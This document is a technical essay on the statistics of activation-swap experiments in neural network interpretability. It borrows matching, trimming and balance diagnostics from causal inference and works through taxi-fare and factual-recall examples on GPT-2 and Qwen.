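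The experiment also needed 400 low-confidence recipients, but only 221 were available, so the researchers sampled them with replacement. Such a sample contains about 185 different questions on average (own calculation), so the results for low-confidence recipients rest on less evidence than 400 different questions would provide.

### How self-matches inflate the score

Redwood Research's procedure allows self-matches, which count as perfect results. If a proportion q of the draws are self-matches, spread evenly over the recipients, and the real swaps recover a proportion S of the loss, then

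**reported score = q + (1 − q) × S**

If half the draws are self-matches, a true score of 40% reads as 70%.

A recipient with k other donors draws itself with probability 1 ÷ (k + 1). In the example above, self-matches make up about 5% of draws with two features, 43% with three and 91% with four. A true score of 40% would be measured as 43%, 66% and 94%, respectively (own calculations). A more detailed hypothesis therefore seems better, although the experiment tests less of it. Narrowing the caliper inflates the score in the same way, which distorts the tolerance curve.

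An experimenter who knows q can solve the formula for S, but self-matches are usually concentrated among recipients with unusual feature values, and swaps may affect those recipients differently. Removing each recipient from its own pool is safer. With exact classes or bins, this doesn't change the overall distribution of donors if every class has at least two members (own derivation). In a class of m inputs, each of the other m − 1 inputs draws a given input with probability 1 ÷ (m − 1), so every input is a donor once on average.

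### Recipients with no donor

Once self-matches are gone, some recipients may have no donor. The experimenter can widen the caliper, create new inputs, report a range of possible scores, or drop those recipients.

Widening the caliper for all recipients avoids dropping any of them but increases the tolerance error. With the four features above, a caliper of about 0.16 would restore an average of 20 donors. If the network simply adds the four features, the tolerance error would rise from about 0.5 points to about 5 (own calculation).

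Che and colleagues instead propose an *adaptive caliper*, which stays at its normal width for a unit that has a match and otherwise widens to reach the nearest one. With a normal caliper of 1 km and the six trips of 1.0, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 5.9 and 9.6 km, the caliper would widen to 1.8 km for the shortest trip, 2.4 km for the 5.9 km trip and 3.7 km for the longest. If the fare is 1 per kilometre, those three trips would produce 97% of the total squared error (own calculation). Adaptive calipers are therefore risky in a swap experiment unless the experimenter also reports the score without the poorly matched recipients.

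Creating donors is the best remedy when it is easy, as with strings of parentheses or trip descriptions. With ordinary text, it is harder to change everything except the hypothesis feature and keep the text natural. The experimenter should at least check that the network performs as well on the new inputs as on the old ones.

The range of possible overall scores shows how much the missing donors could matter. Suppose 14% of recipients have no donor and the rest have a score of 80%. If the missing scores could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall score is between 69% and 83%. With 82% unmatched, the range is 14% to 96%, which is practically uninformative (own calculations). The bottom of each range assumes that swaps can't do more damage than shuffled labels, which isn't guaranteed. The top is the score the experimenter would have reported after matching every unmatched recipient to itself.

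### Trimming changes the question

Statisticians call the removal of units without good matches *trimming*. *Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021) describes two popular rules. One removes controls whose propensity scores are below the lowest treated score, and treated units whose scores are above the highest control score. In the tutoring example, this would remove the tutored pupil T3 and the untutored pupils C3, C4 and C5. The other keeps only units whose scores are within a fixed range. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 would remove only T3, whose score is 0.95, and C5, whose score is 0.07.

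Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, give a reason for the range 0.1 to 0.9. Under their assumptions, a unit with propensity score e contributes to the variance of the estimate in proportion to 1 ÷ [e(1 − e)]. This expression is 4 for a score of 0.5, about 11 for 0.1 and about 101 for 0.01. Dropping units with scores near 0 or 1 can therefore make the estimate more precise, even though the sample is smaller. The best cut-off depends on the distribution of scores, but 0.1 to 0.9 is a good approximation for many distributions.

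Trimming can remove most of a dataset. When Crump and colleagues applied their method to a well-known dataset on labour market programmes, in which most of the controls were very different from the people treated, it dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 observations. Even so, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) concludes that trimming is often more important than the choice of estimation method when overlap is poor.

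Trimming changes the estimand, which is what the title *Moving the Goalposts* refers to. Che and colleagues call the new quantity the *feasible* average effect because it covers only the treated units that have a match. In a swap experiment, L(c) similarly becomes an average over recipients with donors. Suppose that short trips make up 90% of a dataset and score 95%, and the rest are long trips that would score 45% if they had donors. If shuffling the labels raises the loss equally in both groups, the full score would be 90%, but the trimmed experiment gives 95% (own calculation).

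The 0.1–0.9 rule doesn't apply directly, because swap experiments have no propensity scores. The closest equivalent is a minimum number of donors. Low precision is usually not a good reason to drop a recipient with only one or two donors, since the experimenter averages over many recipients. A recipient with no donors must be dropped unless one of the other remedies works.

Stuart suggests that, when an experimenter has to drop many units, a rule based on one or two covariates makes the results easier to interpret. For example, a score for "trips under 20 km" is more useful to a reader than a score for "trips with at least one donor". The experimenter must compute both the original and shuffled losses on the remaining recipients. When comparing calipers, the experimenter should use the recipients that have donors at the narrowest caliper for all of them. Otherwise the score may change because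 the inputs have changed.

### Which dataset supplies the donors

Drawing donors from a larger dataset increases the counts, but it can make the test much harder to pass. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using language models trained on Python code. Most of the models' weights were zero, which made their workings easier to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they looked for the smallest set of components that could do the task, called a *circuit*. They tested a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations from the training data.

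Causal scrubbing would replace those components with activations from random training inputs. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy, partly because random draws add more error than means do. If a supposedly irrelevant component still affects the output linearly, replacing it with its mean adds a squared error equal to the variance of its contribution, and replacing it with a random draw adds twice that (own calculation).

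Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, but they defend using averages. They argue that an unnatural average matters only if the circuit depends on the replaced components, and that in that case it should harm performance much more often than it helps. This is plausible as a general tendency, but it doesn't rule out exceptions like Redwood Research's example, in which mean ablation improved the predictions.

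They make a stronger argument against drawing donors from too narrow a pool. In one task, the model has to work out from earlier code whether a variable is a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that use the same variable name but differ in the variable's type. Swapping activations within a pair never changes the name, so the swaps can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. They found good scores substantially easier to get with these swaps, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying to them.

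The experiment can't test anything that every donor has in common with its recipient. In the taxi example, matching exactly on distance gives a score of 92% because the hypothesis leaves out the night charge. If the experimenter also matched trips on whether they took place by day or night, the score would rise to 100%, and the experimenter wouldn't notice the omission.

The donor pool should match the scope of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a component is irrelevant to a particular task, donors can come from that task. If it is that the component is irrelevant whenever the model processes Python code, donors need to come from Python code in general.

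### Unusual combinations of activations

Even when a recipient has plenty of donors, a swap can put the network in an internal state that it never normally produces. The donor's activation is ordinary in its own run, but the swap combines it with activations from a different input.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc. Suppose a network's natural states are points inside a disc of radius r around the origin. One input's state is (r, 0) and another's is (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. If the states fill the disc evenly, about 9% of random swaps land outside it (own calculation). Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can produce unnatural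 states for every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

These states aren't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states *harmless* if it doesn't affect later layers, and *pernicious* if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. They add that the harm depends on what the researcher claims.

When the hypothesis feature is the only thing that connects a component to the rest of the network's state, donors that match exactly on that feature produce only natural combinations. But components often share other information, such as the topic of a text, which is present in the activations even if it is irrelevant under the hypothesis. Requiring donors to match on topic as well would make the combinations more natural, but it would leave fewer donors, and the ablation would no longer test whether topic matters.

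#### Comparing activations with natural variation

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether their interventions had produced unnatural activations by comparing altered and original activations on two measures. *Cosine similarity* measures whether two activations point in the same direction, and the *norm ratio* compares their lengths. As a reference, they compared pairs of natural activations from 3,000 questions.

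The most important position was the line break after the answer, where the model seems to store its confidence. There, the middle 90% of natural pairs had cosine similarities between 0.998 and 1.000 and norm ratios between 0.90 and 1.10. Replacing the activation with an average gave a cosine similarity of 0.999 and a norm ratio of 0.995, both within these ranges. The researchers also *steered* the model by adding a fixed direction to the activation. At the stronger of their two main settings, this gave cosine similarities of 0.992 and 0.994. Both are slightly below the natural range, although the researchers describe all their results as within it.

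The published figures cover steering, averaging and restoring activations, but not the swaps between questions. A swap of a whole activation would almost certainly pass, because the donor's and recipient's activations are a natural pair. The check compares one position at a time, so it can't detect an unusual combination. Cosine similarity also barely distinguishes activations when unrelated questions already score 0.998. Subtracting the average activation first would make differences easier to see.

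A comparison with the next token in the prompt is more convincing. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the model's answer, then restored the original activation at either the line break or the next token. The activations at both positions had moved about equally far from their original values. Restoring the one at the line break recovered 24.3% of the model's confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered none, a difference that general disruption would not explain.

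*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI responses, fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations and automatically flags any replacement with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. That cut-off is much too low for activations with many dimensions. If natural activations have 100 dimensions and are normally distributed, their typical distance is about 10, so the check would flag nearly all of them (own calculation). An experimenter could instead set the cut-off using natural activations that were not used to fit the distribution.

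The library then labels a flagged replacement pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores. But replacing an important component should have a large effect even when nothing has gone wrong.

#### Looking downstream

Distance from natural activations may be a poor guide in any case. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts, so the researchers could tell exactly which interventions relied on them. They then tested how well various measures identified the interventions that had produced the predicted answer through a hidden pathway. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns, and at most 0.62 on any task.

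Liu and Chen's own method limits each neuron in later layers to the range of values it has in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's decision disappears. The method scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also compares combinations did better in most cases, but was still at chance on the pronoun task with one model.

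Unnatural combinations are also the main worry when swapping between matched inputs, and there is no reliable test for them yet. The factual recall experiment in a later section uses another warning sign, based on a Sobol index, which measures how much of an output's variance comes from a particular source.

The practical risk may be smaller than these results suggest. Many of Liu and Chen's interventions were more extreme than a swap, such as adding up to five times the average difference between two groups. In unmodified versions of three of the four models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their natural ranges, although this figure can't include unnatural combinations of neuron values.

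### Selecting inputs on which swaps succeed

Trimming removes recipients that the experimenter can't test. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) first test the inputs, then look for a subset on which the explanation works. They use interchange interventions, and call two inputs *interchange-consistent* if the simple algorithm correctly predicts the output for swaps in both directions.

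The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a part of the network that seems to represent the variable in the hypothesis.
3. Swap activations between pairs of inputs, and draw a graph that connects each consistent pair. Search the graph for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

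The third step looks for groups in which nearly everything is connected to everything else because consistency, like caliper matching, isn't transitive.

The groups can be used to find what is wrong with an explanation. In one experiment, a model read a list of ten short statements, such as who filled a cup with which drink, and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were consistent. The successful group contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, so the explanation worked near the ends of the list and failed in the middle.

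In another experiment, the researchers tested a part of a model that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3% of swaps overall gave the predicted result, but about 98% did among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. The activations distinguished a few large language groups but didn't represent language in general.

A score computed only on the successful group is not comparable with a trimmed score, because selecting inputs whose swaps succeeded guarantees a high score. Crump and colleagues choose their subset using only the covariates and the treatment, to avoid biasing the estimated effect, and Stuart also advises against using outcomes to choose matches. Even if each pair among 1,000 inputs were consistent purely by chance, with an independent probability of 50%, there would usually be a group of 15 inputs in which every pair is consistent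 (own calculation).

The classifier in the fourth step is a safeguard because it shows whether the group can be recognised among new inputs. For the list task, a classifier that used only the statement's position picked out new inputs on which 90% of swaps gave the predicted result. One that used the model's internal features reached 98%. The position rule scores lower but is more useful, because a reader can use it to tell in advance which questions the explanation covers. If the experimenter fixes such a rule and then scores it on fresh inputs, the selection works like trimming by a covariate. The experimenter should also report the score for all inputs, because the questions that the rule leaves out had donors and failed the test.

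## Checking balance between donors and recipients

Even when every recipient has eligible donors, those donors may be unsuitable. Matching studies check for this by comparing the matched groups as wholes, because the estimated effect is usually a difference between two group averages. Stuart points out that propensity score matching makes groups alike without guaranteeing that individual pairs are, and that researchers commonly pool the pairs before estimating the effect. A swap experiment has a separate loss for each pair, so comparing groups isn't enough. The experimenter needs to check three things:

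- *Group balance*: donors as a group resemble recipients as a group on all features.
- *Pair closeness*: each donor's hypothesis feature is close to that of its own recipient.
- *Free variation*: features that are irrelevant under the hypothesis differ within pairs as much as they would if the experimenter had drawn each donor at random from the inputs that share the recipient's hypothesis feature.

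Extra agreement within pairs does not harm the estimate in a matching study, so free variation is unnecessary there. In a swap experiment, however, extra agreement makes the test easier to pass, because the swaps change less than the hypothesis allows.

### Group balance

Two statistics cover most of what researchers check. For a feature z, they are

**standardised mean difference = (mean of z among donors − mean of z among recipients) ÷ standard deviation of z among recipients**

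**variance ratio = variance of z among donors ÷ variance of z among recipients**

The experimenter can compute both before drawing any donors. For each recipient, the experimenter divides a weight of 1 equally among the eligible donors. The sum of the weights a donor receives across all recipients is how often the experiment will use that donor.

Lemma 1 guarantees that exact classes or bins balance the groups on every feature, including ones the experimenter never considered. Calipers, nearest-neighbour rules and separate donor datasets do not guarantee this. In the three-value example, a caliper gives the middle value 44% of the donors instead of a third. Donors and recipients both have a mean of 1, so the standardised mean difference is zero, but the variance is 5/9 among donors and 2/3 among recipients, a variance ratio of 0.83 (own calculation).

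Stuart also recommends comparing the means of squares and products of features. Subtracting the mean before squaring helps. In the three-value example, the standardised difference is 0.07 for the plain square but 0.24 for the squared distance from the mean (own calculations).

#### How much balance is enough

The usual limit for the standardised mean difference is 0.1 in either direction. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (Kaul and Kim, 2025) cites Zubizarreta (2015), who noted that matching studies had adopted this value but that the right one depends on the problem. Stricter limits can be impossible to meet. In one benchmark with 4,802 participants and 58 covariates per study, two popular weighting methods for balancing groups failed on more than 40% of the studies because of problems with the tolerance.

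The right limit on imbalance depends on how strongly the covariates affect the outcome. In Kaul and Kim's simplest bound, the outcome is a weighted sum of the covariates, and the error due to imbalance is at most the largest imbalance times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An imbalance of 0.1 is therefore harmless if the covariates barely affect the outcome but serious if they affect it strongly.

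A similar calculation is possible for a swap experiment (own derivation). The average squared gap between donor and recipient equals the squared difference in means plus the variance of the gaps. With a linear readout and squared error, a mean difference of 0.1 standard deviations in the hypothesis feature therefore lowers the score by 0.5 points, and a difference of 0.25 lowers it by about 3, so 0.1 is a reasonable limit for most purposes.

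The conventional limits for the variance ratio, 0.5 and 2, are less relevant to swap experiments. Linden (2026) traces them in *Beyond the Mean* to simulations by Cochran and Rubin of studies that use regression to correct the remaining bias. At a ratio of 2 or 0.5, the correction largely failed or made the bias worse. Swap experiments don't normally involve such a correction.

Linden's own simulations cover a different problem. The groups have equal means, but the outcome depends on the square of the covariate and the analyst's model leaves out the square, so the bias comes entirely from the difference in variance. A version of the above-2 rule cleared 98.9% of the balanced cases but flagged only 3% to 17% of the imbalanced ones, depending on the mechanism.

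Linden proposes a new statistic for comparing several groups, which for two groups of equal size is half the absolute logarithm of the variance ratio. In the simulations, values below about 0.10 were reasonably reassuring, values above about 0.30 usually indicated a problem, and the interpretation of values in between depended on context. For two equal groups, these limits correspond to variance ratios of about 1.22 and 1.82, or their reciprocals (own calculation). The three-value example has a value of 0.09, just inside the reassuring range. Linden offers the ranges as a starting point and advises researchers to simulate their own design where they can. This is easy in a swap experiment, because the experimenter can reweight the donors to match the recipients and see whether the score changes.

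Significance tests are a poor substitute for these statistics. Stuart cites an example in which randomly discarding controls seemed to improve balance, but only because the test had less data to detect the imbalance. Swap experiments can have the opposite problem, since a test on a million pairs would detect differences far too small to matter.

#### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

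Comparing means and variances only checks the features that the experimenter has listed. A classifier trained to tell donors from recipients can find other differences, such as donors that tend to be shorter texts. The usual measure of its success is the *C statistic*, the probability that it gives a random donor a higher "donor" score than a random recipient. Random guessing gives 0.5. If a feature is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, a standardised mean difference of 0.1 corresponds to a C statistic of only 0.53 (own calculation).

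The classifier has to be flexible enough to detect differences that leave the means equal. In the three-value example, a logistic regression on the value itself would score 0.5, because the means are equal. A classifier that could treat the middle value separately would score 0.56 (own calculation).

Wan objects that the C statistic doesn't show the direction of an imbalance, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel when researchers average it over many samples. It also tends to rise as the sample shrinks, even if the matching is sound. Testing the classifier on inputs it didn't see in training largely solves this problem. Since the same input can be both a donor and a recipient, all its appearances should go in the same set, either training or test.

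### Pair closeness

The tolerance limits the gap between donor and recipient, but most pairs are closer than the limit, and the score depends on the gaps in all pairs. In the taxi example with a tolerance of 3 km, about a quarter of the draws have no gap in distance, and about a third have a gap of exactly 3 km (own calculation). Another dataset could have the same maximum gap but a much smaller average gap.

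A useful summary of the gaps is

**pair agreement = 1 − (average squared gap) ÷ (2 × variance of the feature)**

Pair agreement is 1 if donors always match their recipients exactly and about 0 if the experimenter draws donors at random from the whole dataset. If donors and recipients have the same distribution, it equals the ordinary correlation between their values. With a linear readout and squared error, it also equals the score that a correct hypothesis would get (own derivation). In the taxi example, the average squared gap is 4 and the variance of distance is 11.5, so pair agreement is 1 − 4/23, or 83%. The correct hypothesis received the same score when the company dropped its night charge. The experimenter can therefore calculate the tolerance error for a linear readout without running the network.

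A single average can still hide a few very poor matches. Suppose 99% of pairs have a gap of 0.1 standard deviations and 1% have a gap of 3. The average squared gap is then about 0.1 variances, a loss of 5 points, and the worst 1% of pairs account for 90% of it (own calculation). The median gap alone would make the matching look excellent and the maximum alone would make it look terrible, so it is better to report several percentiles along with the maximum and the average squared gap. For a threshold readout, the most useful number is the proportion of pairs that fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

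### Free variation

Redwood Research's proof that causal scrubbing is as random as possible depends on a component's new inputs being independent of the inputs elsewhere in the network, given the value of the hypothesis feature. Anything else that donors and recipients have in common breaks this independence.

To measure this, let z be a feature that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. For each input, let r be the difference between its value of z and the average z of all inputs with the same hypothesis feature. Writing r for the recipient and r′ for the donor,

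**conditional pair correlation = average of (r × r′) ÷ average of r²**

The result is 0 on average if the irrelevant feature varies freely, and 1 if donor and recipient always agree on it. When the hypothesis feature is continuous, regressing z on that feature can give the averages.

In this example, the hypothesis is that a component represents only distance, and the data are four 5 km taxi trips, two by day and two by night. With night coded as 1 and day as 0, the average is ½, so r is ½ for night trips and −½ for day trips. The table compares two ways of assigning donors, both using only 5 km trips (own calculations).

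| Recipient | Donor in experiment A | r × r′ | Donor in experiment B | r × r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | ¼ | Day | ¼ |
| Day | Night | −¼ | Day | ¼ |
| Night | Day | −¼ | Night | ¼ |
| Night | Night | ¼ | Night | ¼ |
| Conditional pair correlation | | 0 | | 1 |

Both experiments use two day trips and two night trips as donors, so the groups are perfectly balanced, and every pair has a distance gap of zero. But experiment A scores 92%, which shows that the hypothesis omits the night charge, while experiment B scores 100% and doesn't reveal the omission.

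Partial agreement between donors and recipients lowers the measured error. With a linear readout, squared error and exact matches on the hypothesis feature, the measured error is the true error multiplied by 1 minus the conditional pair correlation (own derivation). If 90% of pairs had the same time of day, this correlation would be 0.8, and a hypothesis error of 8 points would be measured as 1.6. Dividing 1.6 by 0.2 recovers the 8 points. This correction is unreliable when the correlation is close to 1, because almost no variation is left to measure.

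#### What counts as free

Donors and recipients may agree on an irrelevant feature only because it is related to the hypothesis feature. Suppose 80% of long trips and 20% of short ones are at night. Two random trips of the same length then agree on time of day 68% of the time. An experimenter who expected 50% would wrongly suspect the donor rule. The conditional pair correlation, however, is 0, because it compares each trip with others of the same length.

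A correlation of 0 means that the donor rule isn't restricting the variation, but the dataset can still restrict it. In this example, only 64% of the variance in time of day remains among trips of the same length, so exact matching would show a hypothesis error of about 5 points instead of 8 (own calculations).

A small negative value is also normal. If a recipient can't be its own donor and has m − 1 others in its class, and the experimenter calculates the averages from the same inputs, the expected value is −1/(m − 1) (own derivation).

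Drawing at random from all the inputs within the tolerance gives free variation, apart from small effects near the edges of the data. Problems arise when the experimenter adds other requirements or creates donors by editing recipients. An edited trip description may have a new time of day but keep the same street names, wording and length. The previous section recommended creating donors when real ones are scarce, and the main thing to check in that case is whether the donors still share such features with their recipients.

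The experimenter can't list every irrelevant feature, but a classifier can help detect agreement on the unlisted ones too. Shuffling the donors among recipients with the same hypothesis feature produces a comparison set in which any other agreement is due to chance. If the classifier can distinguish the real pairs from the shuffled ones, donors and recipients have something else in common.

More variation doesn't always make a test harder. Redwood Research lets the irrelevant inputs to one component come from a single donor, partly because it wants to keep some of the inputs' normal correlations, although it isn't sure which of them matter. An experimenter may have the same reason for letting some irrelevant features match between donor and recipient. The score then applies to a weaker hypothesis that permits fewer swaps, and the experimenter should report which features were free to vary.

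### Matching on too much

Experimenters often add features to the matching rule to keep the donors realistic. Suppose that the taxi researcher requires donors to be within 1 km of the recipient's distance, then adds the requirement that the fare must also be within 1. This seems like a stricter version of the same experiment. The results for the original taxi dataset, which includes the night charge, are as follows (own calculations):

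| | Distance within 1 km | Distance within 1 km and fare within 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference, for distance and for time of day | 0 | 0 |
| Variance ratio, for distance and for time of day | 1 | 1 |
| Largest gap in distance | 1 km | 1 km |
| Average squared gap in distance | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Pairs with the same time of day | 50% | 83% |
| Conditional pair correlation for time of day | 0 | 0.67 |
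| Score | 90% | 98% |

The added requirement raises the score by 8 points without making the distances closer. It excludes most of the donors that would have revealed the night charge, because a change in the time of day usually changes the fare by more than 1. The remaining donors with a different time of day all have distances that partly offset the charge. For example, a 2 km day trip costs 2, and its only eligible night donor is a 1 km trip that costs 3.

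Neither group balance nor pair closeness reveals the problem. A classifier using only time of day could distinguish these pairs from pairs matched only on distance, with a C statistic of 0.67.

The fare is a particular problem because it is the network's output. Matching on the output selects donors whose activations have similar effects, which is close to selecting swaps that will succeed. The same concern applies, less severely, to any distance measure that includes the output or something closely related to it. Guo and colleagues, for instance, match on a model's output margin and on how much each layer contributes to it. They say the rule is mainly meant to keep donors realistic while letting the relevant content vary, and they report separate balance diagnostics.

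### The propensity score matching paradox

Researchers have also long disputed how closely pairs need to match on propensity scores. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that making these matches stricter can eventually worsen balance, which they call the *propensity score matching paradox*.

They compare two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, a coin flip decides whether each person is treated, so the groups can differ by chance. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher pairs people with identical covariates, then treats one person in each pair at random. This rules out chance differences in those covariates. Matching on covariates can approximate a fully blocked experiment, but matching on propensity scores can approximate only a completely randomised one, because two people with the same score may have different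 covariates.

The paradox arises because, once matched people have nearly equal propensity scores, the small differences that remain are only weakly related to how much their covariates differ. Continuing to remove the pairs with the largest differences in score therefore has about the same effect on the covariates as removing pairs at random.

Random removal increases imbalance. Suppose the treated and control groups each contain one man and one woman. If the researcher randomly keeps one person from each group, there is a 50% chance that the two will be of different sexes, which would make a perfectly balanced dataset completely imbalanced.

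King and Nielsen found this pattern in data from two published studies, one on civic education in Kenya and one on sudden cuts in foreign aid. In both, imbalance rose as soon as they began removing the worst propensity score matches. When they matched on the covariates instead, removing the worst matches reduced imbalance. They found similar patterns in most of more than 20 unpublished datasets. King and Nielsen also simulated data with a true effect of 2 and fitted 512 regression models to each matched dataset. As the caliper narrowed, the models' estimates first became more similar and then diverged, and the largest estimate moved further from the truth.

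Wan replies that covariate differences between people with the same propensity score are due to chance and average out over many pairs. King and Nielsen's distance-based measure can't show this averaging. Wan simulated 5,000 datasets of 1,500 people with five covariates. The average standardised mean difference for one covariate stayed close to zero as the caliper narrowed below 0.2 standard deviations. The distance between the groups' means was smallest at 0.2 and rose as the caliper narrowed further, because fewer pairs remained and chance differences were larger. Wan also argues that the bias in King and Nielsen's simulations arose because they chose the largest of the 512 estimates, which would be biased even in a randomised experiment.

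*On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) disputes the proposed remedy. The propensity score is the coarsest summary that balances the covariates, so matching on anything more detailed, including the covariates themselves, would worsen the problems the paper finds in matching without replacement.

Wan is right that the paradox doesn't imply a systematic bias, but King and Nielsen are right that a researcher has only one dataset, in which chance differences may not have averaged out. Their practical advice is closer than their conclusions. Wan sees no reason to keep narrowing the caliper once the groups are balanced, and King and Nielsen advise researchers who still use propensity scores to stop narrowing it before the paradox appears.

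The paradox has little direct bearing on swap experiments because they don't use propensity scores. Narrowing the tolerance on the hypothesis feature reduces the gaps in that feature, as long as real donors remain. But random loss of data is still a concern if the experimenter drops recipients without donors. The standardised mean difference between two random groups of 200 exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time, compared with about 0.2% for groups of 2,000 (own calculation).

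King and Nielsen recommend matching on all the covariates, but in a swap experiment this would do more harm than the paradox, because it would remove the free variation that the test depends on. The differences they object to, between people with the same score but different covariates, are useful when a hypothesis feature combines several quantities. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component represents the whole fare. A 5 km trip at night and a 7 km trip by day both cost 7, so swapping between them shouldn't change the prediction. If the component represented only distance, and another part of the network added the night charge, the same swap would change the prediction by 2. Matching on distance and time of day as well would rule out this swap.

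## A matched-donor experiment on factual recall

In June 2026, Guo and colleagues published an experiment on how language models recall facts. They chose donors by nearest-neighbour matching, varied how many neighbours could serve as donors, and checked the balance of the resulting pairs. Most of the choices discussed so far affect how to interpret their results.

### The design

The researchers used two language models, GPT-2 small (12 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). Each layer has an attention block, made up of attention heads, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Every block adds its output to a running total that later blocks take as input. The researchers counted each block as one component, which gives 24 components in GPT-2 small and 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

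The main task uses prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. For "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the correct answer is "Yahoo". In the second task, the model works out which person in a sentence receives something, and in the third, it continues a repeated sequence. Each task has 500 pairs of prompts. The outcome is the *margin*, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a particular wrong answer.

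The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model normally on every prompt. Record the margin and how much each layer contributes directly to the answer's score, then standardise these features.
2. For each recipient, draw a donor from its ten nearest neighbours on these features.
3. Run the model on the recipient, but replace one component's output at the last position of the prompt with the donor's.
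4. Run it again with zeros in place of that output.

In GPT-2 small, the match uses 13 features, one for the margin and one for each layer, so it can be close overall but loose on the margin.

When the researchers replaced the first MLP's output on the Yahoo prompt with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the answer "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th.

### Two indices and their difference

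Guo and colleagues adapt Sobol indices, which measure how much of an output's variance comes from each source, to the components of a network:

**swap index = average of (margin − margin after the swap)² ÷ (2 × variance of the margin)**

The *zero index* uses the same formula, but with the margin after zero ablation. The squared difference in margin between two random prompts averages twice the variance, so an index of 1 means that changing one component alters the margin as much as changing the whole prompt. Subtracting the swap index from 1 therefore gives the percentage of loss recovered, where the loss is the squared change in margin (own derivation).

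The researchers then subtract the zero index from the swap index. If the difference is positive, the wrong content does more damage than no content, and they call the component a content channel. If it is negative, they call the component a substrate, meaning that the network needs it even though its exact content matters less.

The two interventions aren't equally strong, however. With a linear readout, swapping in a random donor adds 2v to the squared error and mean ablation adds v, where v is the variance of the component's contribution to the margin. Zero ablation adds v + m², where m is the mean of that contribution (own derivation). The swap therefore adds more error than zero ablation whenever v is larger than m², even if both are tiny. Guo and colleagues derive essentially the same condition. With a linear readout, the swap-to-zero ratio of added error can't exceed 2, and the swap-to-mean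 ratio is always 2.

### Results for the first MLP

On factual recall, GPT-2 small's first MLP had the highest swap index, 0.181, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.24. The attention block in layer 9 (counting from zero) came second with 0.044. The first MLP's zero index was about 0.078, so its swap index was 0.103 higher, or 2.31 times as large.

Other methods ranked the first MLP much lower among the 24 components. It came 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct contribution to the answer and 13th by AtP*, a gradient-based approximation to swapping. The researchers conclude that deletion underestimates components that carry content.

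Part of the disagreement may come from how the methods average their results. In a later test, the researchers ranked components under zero ablation by the average drop in margin, which lets increases and decreases cancel. The swap index squares each change before averaging. When the researchers squared the changes from mean ablation, the first MLP again came first, with an index of 0.103. According to a caption in the appendix, it also came first under zero ablation. The gap between 1st and 9th place is therefore weak evidence that swapping finds something deletion misses.

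The researchers also use mean ablation to check the sign of the difference. On the same pairs, the first MLP's swap index was 0.170, so the difference was still positive, at 0.067. But with a linear readout, this difference is positive for any component whose contribution varies, so the check adds little evidence.

The ratio of 2.31 is slightly above the linear maximum of 2, which could be chance. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first MLP's ratio was 5.37, which is more likely to reflect a nonlinear readout. The first *attention* block had the largest swap index in that model, and its difference was strongly negative. That block is a substrate by Guo and colleagues' definitions, although they treat the result as the same early-layer finding in a different type of block. So only the first MLP's positive difference appears in both models.

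A component's role also depends on the task. When GPT-2 small had to identify who receives something, the first MLP's difference was −0.122 and the layer-9 attention block's was +0.446.

The researchers ran two further tests of whether the ranking reflects something the model uses. In the first, holding the outputs of later layers at their original values removed 82% of the squared change caused by swapping the first MLP, so later layers process the swapped information instead of just passing it along. In the second, the researchers kept only the top-ranked components and set the rest to zero. With two components kept, accuracy was 70.0% under the swap ranking and 57.4% under the zero-ablation ranking. With four, the zero-ablation ranking did slightly better (78.0% against 75.4%), and with eight the two rankings were practically equal.

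### Holding the subject or the relation fixed

A factual prompt has a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, and a relation, such as "is owned by". To find out which one a component carries, Guo and colleagues took 47 subjects that each appear with at least three relations. They formed 141 pairs of each of three kinds and computed the swap index for each kind:

| Donor | First MLP | Layer-9 attention |
|---|---|---|
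| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | Little change |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |

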